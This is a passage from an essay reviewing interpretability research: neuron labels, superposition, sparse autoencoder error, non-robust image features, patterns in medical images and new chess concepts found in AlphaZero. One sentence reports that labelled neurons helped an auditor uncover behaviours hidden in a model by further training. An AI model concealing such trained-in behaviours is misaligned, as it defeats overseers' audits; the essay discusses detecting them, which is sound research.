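A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer tests on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a neuron's label, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though labels that are too broad can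 also pass this test, as the "stop" example showed. More convincingly, new texts written from the labels activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results mainly concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic. The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. The suggestion is fair because a label that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that make a model behave unexpectedly.

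### Ordinary reasons for a missing label

The labelling tool may be the problem. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated passages, but in many of these the next word was "boat". The tool used only the text before each activation, so its labels missed the connection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Its automatic label describes only what activates it and doesn't mention John. If the tool is the problem, a better one should find a short label for the same neuron that predicts its activity on new text.

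Researchers may also be trying to label the wrong unit, as with the randomly mixed units that Bau and colleagues tested. If so, some direction across several neurons should have a simpler label than any of those neurons, and changing the activations along it should have a more specific effect on the output.

Other neurons signal that something is missing from the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a classifier might recognise an Irish setter partly by the lack of a spaniel's snout. Suppose that a neuron adds 1 for a dog, subtracts 2 for a spaniel's snout and turns negative sums into 0:

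| Picture | Dog | Spaniel's snout | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spaniel | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures that activate this neuron most show dogs of other breeds, so a labeller would probably write "dog" and then find that the label fails for spaniels. The output alone can't explain the failure, because it is 0 for both the spaniel and the car. Hesse and colleagues therefore look for inputs that make the sum as low as possible, which here would contain spaniels' snouts. They also examine which parts of pictures from other classes lower the score for "setter". They tried both methods on a small network built to detect rightward motion without leftward motion. The modified tools revealed the role of leftward motion, which standard tools had missed.

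The "not" in a compositional label such as "water AND NOT blue" is weaker evidence of this kind of feature. It means only that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with blue ones, which could happen even if blue had no effect on the neuron. To find out whether blue suppresses the neuron, a researcher has to add blue to the input and see whether the activation falls.

A feature may also need a long description. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense given the one before, but no single property connects all three, and people have no concept that covers exactly these cases. A neuron with thirty such offshoots might need a list of thirty items. If so, longer labels should predict its activity on new text better than shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues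 found no such improvement for the letter features they studied, at least with labels of up to 20 words.

Failing to label a feature is therefore poor evidence that it represents a concept only machines use. A researcher would have to show that the feature affects the output and that better tools, other units, longer labels and tests for whether it responds to something's absence all fail to explain it. She would also need some sign that the feature is more than noise, such as another program learning from examples to recognise new instances. None of the neurons discussed here is a confirmed case. The 2 to 4% that Cammarata does not yet understand would be a natural place to look.

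### The dispute over superposition

Researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders largely because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks let features overlap. If it is correct, one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and looking for what they have in common would be futile.

Much of the original evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

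Cammarata now thinks that both examples were misread. He says that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he believes that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. This interpretation is easy to test, because a plain V should activate the neuron and a cat or car without a V should not.

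He proposes instead that a neuron grows offshoots from things it already detects, as the "iy" neuron did, and calls this recursive generalization. To compare this with superposition, he trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in smaller networks should combine unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds. In the last layer, where the original network had almost no interpretable neurons, he now finds 99 to 100% easily interpretable, with the same network size and training data.

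This is his best evidence, because the two hypotheses predict different results. But an image classifier has much less to represent than a language model, and the original architecture still produces messy neurons when he retrains it. He attributes them to design flaws that made the later layers overflow. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks are still good evidence that superposition can occur, so the dispute is about how common it is in large networks and where it occurs.

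Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons in language models contribute to the output. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the model's activations. A neuron used for both cats and cars would therefore tend to add something related to both, even if only a cat was present. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This is evidence against the idea that neurons widely combine arbitrary concepts, but their method may miss parts of a vector that correspond to nothing people can name.

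Superposition might also be common in one part of a language model and rare in another. Cammarata's figures concern neurons inside the layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in those neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. She does expect something like it in the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads from and adds to, because it needs much more compression. If she is right, most neurons could have simple labels, but researchers would still need a way to separate many overlapping directions in the residual stream.

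In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

### Do labelled neurons explain behaviour?

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a model's behaviour depends on how its neurons work together. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

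Large models use many neurons on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in part of their model, and the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took this 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect 20-word label in plain English, describing what the largest model does on one token would take 5.7 million words, which is hardly a usable length.

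Tigges and colleagues tested a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Their figure leaves out one expert that is always active. With that expert included, inneratom-ai estimates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai also found that neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens they received. A labelling study to test the 90% claim is still to come.

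A particular behaviour may involve far fewer neurons than the model's full computation on a token. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons directly to trace the circuits behind particular outputs. This makes it more practical to explain behaviour in terms of neurons, but a small circuit can still contain neurons with wrong labels, and labels alone don't explain how the neurons interact.

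Labelled neurons have some practical value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training. A few good clues can help an auditor even if the labels don't account for most of the model's computation.

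### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The features of a sparse autoencoder also don't add up to the original activations, and the part they miss has no label. Bushnaq (2024) argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this missing part matters much more than the usual scores suggest. When researchers replaced the activations at one point in a language model with a reconstruction by one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

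Suppose that training a model with ten times as much computing power lowers its loss from 2.2 to 2.0, and that inserting an autoencoder raises the loss back to 2.2. The autoencoder has cancelled the benefit of 90% of the computing power. But researchers often compare the loss with the loss when the activations are set to zero. If that loss is 10, the autoencoder recovers (10 − 2.2)/(10 − 2.0), or 97.5%, of the difference, which sounds excellent. Leo Gao, another researcher, largely agreed with Bushnaq and called such scores misleadingly high. Nanda agreed too, but warned that converting loss into computing power is difficult in practice. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues report may also represent a larger loss of ability than it seems.

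These figures measure only how much is missing. Some of the missing part must consist of concepts people can name, because the training objective discourages weak activity even for features that the autoencoder has learned. If a feature at right angles to all the others has a true strength of *a* and the autoencoder gives it an activity of *b*, the loss is (*a* − *b*)² + λ*b*, which is lowest when *b* = *a* − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the autoencoder underestimates the feature by 0.05 and drops it entirely if its strength is below 0.05. So if "dogs" is only faintly present, it will end up in the unexplained part, even though people have a word for it. The design that keeps only the *K* largest activities has a similar effect when more than *K* concepts are present.

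The missing part could also include information about how features combine. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three concepts, and a list of active features might not show who bites whom. Claflin proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that networks store such relations alongside the features and that standard autoencoders miss them, but this is still a hypothesis.

Training probes for familiar concepts on the unexplained part alone could show that some of it is nameable. If the probes failed, that part could still contain familiar concepts that nobody had tested for, or that the network stores in a form the probes can't read.

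## Do networks rely on patterns that people cannot see?

If a network relies on a pattern too faint for people to see, nobody will think to put it on a list of concepts, and any label for it will probably describe something else. The best evidence that networks rely on such patterns comes from image classifiers, because researchers can compare what a network uses with what people see in the same picture.

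### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a photograph of a panda in which researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A classifier then identified the animal as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An altered picture that fools one network often makes others give the same wrong answer. Many researchers thought such errors were flukes, caused by quirks that a network had memorised from its training pictures, but that didn't explain why different networks made the same mistake.

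Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change patterns that really do help to classify pictures. In their definition, a feature *f* gives each picture *x* a number, scaled so that its average is 0. With two classes, let *y* be +1 for one and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

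average of [ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose a feature for ears averages 0.8, and the worst small change to a picture lowers that to 0.7. The feature is robust because its average stays positive. Now suppose a feature for some fine texture averages 0.5, and the worst small change lowers that by 1.2, to −0.7. This feature is useful but non-robust, because it helps with ordinary pictures but an adversary can make it point to the wrong class.

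The definition doesn't mention people. Ilyas and colleagues infer that people can't make sense of a pattern if changes too small to see can reverse it. That inference is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition alone.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that contain little else of use:

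1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Change the pixels slightly until the classifier reports the wrong class.
4. Label the altered picture with that class. To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

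One version of the experiment used wrong classes chosen at random. The other used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "cat". Both the CIFAR-10 collection, which has small pictures in ten classes, and a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection were used.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
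| Altered pictures, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row, for the fixed rule, is the most convincing, although its figures are the lowest. In the random version, traces of visible features can leak into the alterations, and Gabriel Goh, another researcher, found that these could account for a small part of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, relying on visible features would lead to wrong answers, since a network that learned what dogs look like from the altered pictures would call every dog in the test a cat.

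Eric Wallace objected that the new network was in effect copying the first one, which had learned from correct labels. He is probably right, but the new network could copy only what the small alterations contained. The first network must therefore have responded to useful patterns that people miss when they look at the pictures.

The experiment doesn't measure how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy depends on such patterns, since an ordinary network can also use ears and tails. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists adversarial changes. Networks trained on the rebuilt pictures were much harder to fool but less accurate on normal ones, which suggests that non-robust features usually contribute something to accuracy. However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that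 networks trained on rebuilt pictures still appear to use non-robust features. This may be because a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones, in which case the two kinds can't be cleanly separated.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on these features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network computes. This seems right for complete explanations, but a partial explanation could still faithfully describe how a network uses ears. The results therefore count against the coverage claim, that human concepts account for most of what matters, but they don't measure by how much it fails.

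### Later criticism

Some adversarial examples seem to be flukes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't fool other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing that helps with normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also finds that both non-robust features and bugs make networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that overlap between features inside the network causes adversarial examples.

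Others doubt that the patterns are useful in general. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that they help only networks trained on labelled examples. It also identifies unaltered test pictures on which networks trained to resist adversarial changes do better than standard ones. It argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these pictures.

According to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), networks that used only non-robust features classified several kinds of medical image well above chance. But when the test images differed in quality or style from the training images, using non-robust features alongside robust ones lowered accuracy by 8 to 33% on most collections. Researchers don't yet know whether larger models rely less on such patterns.

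### Real patterns or artefacts?

A pattern that works only on one kind of image may come from how people made the images. The philosopher Buckner argues that an unseen pattern could be an artefact, a regularity that arises from the interaction between the world and the method used to observe it. He says researchers have wrongly assumed that such a pattern must be either noise or a real property of the things in the picture. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a good guide to where the lamp is, but the lens creates the flare. Buckner gives another example from when he lived in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no such auras anywhere else in the country, so they perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but they weren't a feature of it.

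But a pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. We can't tell from high accuracy on new pictures whether a network's unseen pattern is more like the plumage or the flare, because both kinds of pattern predict well.

Buckner doesn't think there is a sharp line between artefacts and real patterns. If an artefact is an unwanted effect of the method, then whether something counts as one depends on what the user wants. The director of a *Star Trek* film, for example, added lens flares on purpose. A viewer who knows what causes flares can also use them to locate a lamp, while one who doesn't might mistake a flare for a phaser beam. Buckner compares this to the problem of deciding which categories we can rely on for predictions, which Nelson Goodman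 illustrated with the invented colour "grue".

He suggests three ways to make progress. The first is to trace where the patterns come from. For instance, image generators used to produce faint checkerboards until researchers traced these to one setting of the method and found a way to reduce them. The second is to analyse the same data with very different methods, since an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. Ilyas and colleagues partly did this by comparing five network designs. The designs that learned most from the altered pictures were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network, so they probably pick up similar patterns. But all five were neural networks that learned from the same pictures, so they could share an artefact of neural networks or of those pictures.

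Buckner's third suggestion is to test whether a pattern is real by intervening on it. If a network predicts how a protein folds from a pattern people cannot understand, and chemists can produce a particular fold by changing that pattern, the pattern is very unlikely to be an artefact. He adds that this test may be too demanding for some sciences, which rely instead on patterns that hold up across many situations. By the intervention test, adversarial examples prove little about dogs, because changing the pixels in a picture of a dog changes the network's answer without changing the dog. It does show that the network uses the pattern.

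### A pattern that no one had noticed

A pattern can be real whether or not people are able to see it. People can learn to see some unnoticed patterns once they know where to look, but no amount of training may be enough for others. The alterations in adversarial examples are good candidates for the second group, because researchers deliberately keep them too small to see. But Buckner cites experiments in which such alterations misled people who saw the image only briefly, and others in which people guessed above chance which label a network would give to various adversarial images.

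Retinal photographs are a clear case of the first kind. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. Eye doctors don't learn to do this and had no reason to try.

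To see what the networks used, the researchers made heatmaps for 100 pictures and showed them to three ophthalmologists, who didn't know what the maps were meant to explain. For predictions of sex, the doctors agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the pictures, and blood vessels in 71%. Like other heatmaps, these show only where the evidence may be. They also came from networks that were smaller and performed worse than the best ones.

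Later studies also found that networks can predict sex from retinal photographs, though often with lower scores. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reported an AUROC of 0.93, but only 78.6% accuracy on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported an AUROC of 0.80 in a mixed population of eye patients.

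Other researchers looked for differences that people could measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes the same team's earlier work on young adults, in which a combination of known measurements predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.78. Women's retinas, for example, were greener and bluer in the photographs, and their optic discs were more oval. But in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues object that this work tested about 40 measurements on the same pictures without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 40 would look significant by chance.

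Delavari and colleagues trained their own network and used heatmaps and similar tools only as a source of ideas. These suggested 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine were significant in 100 new pictures, and five of those were significant again in another 400. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more nodes, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

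They then tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. After a brief training session on the new features, the ophthalmologists improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. So people can learn to see at least part of what distinguishes the two groups, and can describe it in ordinary words. (A later section discusses teaching as a test of an explanation.) It is less certain that the ophthalmologists now use the same features as the network, because the statistical tests looked for differences between eyes, and the network may rely on other differences as well.

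### Race from X-rays

The second medical case is harder to classify. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three collections of chest X-rays from more than 200,000 patients. Radiologists widely believe that this is almost impossible for a person, though that is more an assumption than a measured result. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. On X-rays from a collection they hadn't trained on, they scored 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the group.

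The researchers tested several obvious explanations by predicting race from other information about the patients:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

The researchers also couldn't find the information in any one part of the picture. In most cases, a ninth of the X-ray was nearly as good as the whole. Clipping the brightest areas, to remove signs of bone density, made little difference. When they filtered out everything except fine detail, neither they nor radiologists could tell that the result was an X-ray, but networks trained on such pictures still did well. Networks also did better than chance with X-rays reduced to 4 × 4 pixels, which contain no fine detail.

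A network trained on data in which each group had the same mix of diseases reached an AUROC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the claim that disease plays little part. Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, or balancing the data may have made training harder in some other way.

Later studies found several partial explanations. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces some of the effect to how hospitals take and process the X-rays. This would be an artefact in Buckner's sense, but one that people can describe. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), experts looked at X-rays that a generative model had altered to change a classifier's answer. As the classifier's score for Black patients rose, the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs. The experts warned that such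 differences could reflect social conditions or where the X-ray was taken. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, also points to contextual cues rather than anatomy. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted race much less well than age or sex, and apparently relied on known confounders to predict race.

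So parts of the pattern had merely gone unnoticed. But a person may still be unable to see the whole pattern. Self-reported race is a social category and may have no single bodily sign. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many features together could partly explain how networks predict it. Suppose a network combines 50 independent cues, each normally distributed and each with an AUROC of only 0.60. Together they would give an AUROC of about 0.96. Every cue might have a simple name, such as the height of the collarbones or the contrast setting of the machine. A radiologist could learn to check any one of them, but it would tell her very little, and she could hardly weigh all 50 by eye.

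## What did AlphaZero know that chess players did not?

Doctors had little reason to look for signs of sex in a retina or race in a chest X-ray, so a network could easily find patterns they had missed. Chess is a harder test, because players have studied the game for centuries and written down much of what they know. AlphaZero plays better than any person, although it was trained without human games.

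AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network estimates who will win from a given position and rates each possible move. The search tries sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and picks a move. The studies below look for concepts in the network's activations.

### The human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps. Some of the concepts they probed for came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for concepts such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including details of the pawn structure.

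Most probes' scores measure how much better they did than always guessing the concept's average value, with 0 meaning no better and 1 meaning perfect. For Stockfish's overall verdict on a position, the score after ten layers was very low early in training but above 0.75 from 64,000 training steps onwards. Many concepts became easier to read at around 32,000 steps, roughly when AlphaZero began to play standard openings. Many were also easier to read from the network's layers than from its input, so the network must be computing something related to them.

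This is good evidence for the presence claim, since AlphaZero could not have copied the concepts from people. But the evidence is only correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't change the activations to see whether the moves changed.

The overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones also had limits. Probes for threats and for the balance of material (which pieces each side has left) did best in early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or later layers may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read in any layer, perhaps because the probes could use only a small part of each one.

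Even where a probe succeeded, AlphaZero's network could differ from Stockfish, as it did slightly in estimating who is ahead. The researchers examined the 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation favoured White by the largest margin over Stockfish's own score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

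Finally, McGrath and colleagues used factorisation, which needs no list of concepts, to find 36 recurring patterns in each layer, or 720 in all. One pattern in the third layer showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They suggest they may have looked for the wrong number of patterns, or that some patterns are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers.

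### Looking for concepts that players lack

The popular example of a concept only a machine has is AlphaGo's move 37, but we know much more about the move than about any concept behind it. Kim remarks that people can explain the move in hindsight but can't recognise the same idea elsewhere, which suggests they are missing something. It could be a new concept, a familiar one to which AlphaGo gave unusual weight, or a long calculation. The chess studies can't settle this because they examined other programs playing another game.

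Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players lack. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis, describes the same study and says more about its limits. The search had four steps:

1. Have AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a wide range of openings.
2. Compare two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other. Keep the positions where they prefer different moves and where, according to the stronger version, the difference matters. This left 3,974 positions.
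3. Run AlphaZero's search on each position, and record the line of play it chooses and some worse lines it considered.
4. Find a vector that gives the positions in the chosen line higher scores than those in the worse lines.

The last step is a convex optimisation problem, a type for which a computer can reliably find the best solution. It looks for the vector *v* that minimises

|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻.

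*z*⁺ is the set of activations after some number of moves in the chosen line, and *z*⁻ is the set after the same number of moves in a worse line. The condition must hold at every step and for every worse line. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of *v* to zero, so the concept depends on few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the left side must exceed the right by some margin.

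Suppose a layer has three neurons and the required margin is 1. The chosen line's activations exceed the worse line's by [2, 0, 1] in one comparison and by [−1, 0, 2] in another. The smallest vector (by the sum of its absolute weights) that meets the margin in the first comparison is [0.5, 0, 0], but it gives −0.5 in the second. The smallest vector that meets it in both is [0.2, 0, 0.6], which gives exactly 1 each time. The second neuron gets no weight because its activation is the same for both lines in each comparison.

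AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. For such concepts, the researchers reverse the inequality.

They first tried the method on concepts people already have. For a standard set of strategic themes, the vectors satisfied the condition in at least 90% of new examples. Adding a theme's vector to the activations could also improve AlphaZero's performance on puzzles about that theme. The method can therefore find concepts that affect play, at least when people have chosen the examples.

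To decide which layers to search for new concepts, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, or the number of independent directions it contains. For example, the lists [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 1] have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
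|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19, the last shared layer | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23, which helps choose the move | 6,544 | 6,771 |

They use rank as a rough measure of the number of concepts, and take the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games in layers 19 and 23 as a sign that those games contain concepts that human games don't. The input positions from the two sets of games have almost the same rank, so AlphaZero's aren't obviously more varied. But an independent direction need not be a concept, and the network learned only from AlphaZero's own games, so it may just make finer distinctions among positions like those.

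### Two filters

Many of the vectors would stand for known concepts or fit only the position they came from, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. For each vector, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line scored higher than the worse lines. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

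This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. It guards against vectors that mean only "this is going well", which would also separate good lines from bad ones. Such a vector would fit almost any position, so training on its examples should be no better than training on random ones. The filter isn't perfect, because students trained on a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than the comparison students did. Some of those examples may have been better training material for chess in general.

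The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in grandmasters' games, and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the first error minus the second, and they kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

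The novelty filter is fairly lenient, because even a tiny difference in error is enough to pass it. It also measures what happens in human games rather than what people know, since a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to use it.

### A bishop, a pawn and a queen

One of the surviving concepts includes a position in which White wants a bishop on the square e3. The natural move is to put it there at once, and the grandmaster who saw the puzzle chose that move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn one square. In the line that matters here, Black does so and the bishop retreats to e3.

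White's only gain from the bishop's indirect route is that one black pawn now stands a square further forward. The bishop could have reached the same square directly, and it would be Black's turn either way. The pawn's advance matters because it can't move back, and Black's king soon takes shelter behind it.

A few moves later, White can give up the queen, the most powerful piece, for only a knight and a bishop. Players usually consider this a terrible trade, but the earlier bishop move, which seemed pointless, makes it work here. With the pawn on its new square, Black's king is exposed and White has the better position. White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

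After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever because it provokes the pawn. Schut notes that players already use bishops this way, and suggests that the planned queen sacrifice may be the new element.

A second position with the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move that stops a black knight from advancing, and later pushes a pawn that was helping protect White's own king. The grandmaster called this pawn push "not natural". The reasoning in each position is understandable, but Schut admits that what the two have in common is not immediately clear. She describes the concept only loosely, as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. Many positions that players already understand would fit that description.

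### The four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They report that all four participants were current or former world champions. Each participant attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

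The thesis reports the results as percentages, but the numbers of puzzles are small:

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Solved before | Solved after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) | 1 |
| All | 52 | 13 (25%) | 24 (46%) | 11 |

The fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle in the second set than in the first, and the third solved two more. A gain of two could easily be luck. A player who has a 35% chance of solving any puzzle and learns nothing will solve at least two more in the second set of 12 about a quarter of the time. The first grandmaster's gain of five is harder to explain as luck, but it accounts for almost half of the total gain. The other three together went from solving 13 out of 40 puzzles to 19 out of 40.

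The fact that all four improved is also some evidence, since this would happen by chance one time in 16 if gains and losses were equally likely.

Schut also breaks the results down into 13 tests of a concept. Eight showed an improvement, three showed no change and two showed a decline. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With a total gain of 11 and this mix of rises and falls, it can't be below about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is probably not all luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be if the reported standard error were correct.

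Even a real improvement might not mean that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The study had no control group, and nobody tested the players on a concept they had not been taught, so they may just have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. Schut accepts this possibility but doubts that the effect was large, since top players already work a lot with chess engines. This is reasonable, although AlphaZero's style differs from that of conventional engines. Schut rightly adds that general learning of this kind would still be useful, but it would not show that anyone had acquired a specific new concept.

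The scoring has a similar problem, because matching AlphaZero more often is not quite the same as playing better. AlphaZero's training does not reward quick wins, so it sometimes plays for a slow win where a person would simplify the position and finish the game. A grandmaster who chose the quicker win would get no credit. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because in the second test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

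The players also solved different puzzles before and after studying the concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, which prevents systematic bias, but each test had only four per concept, so one set could easily be harder than the other. A larger study could give half the players the two sets in the opposite order and also test everyone on a concept they had not studied. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

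### New concepts, or old ones with new priorities?

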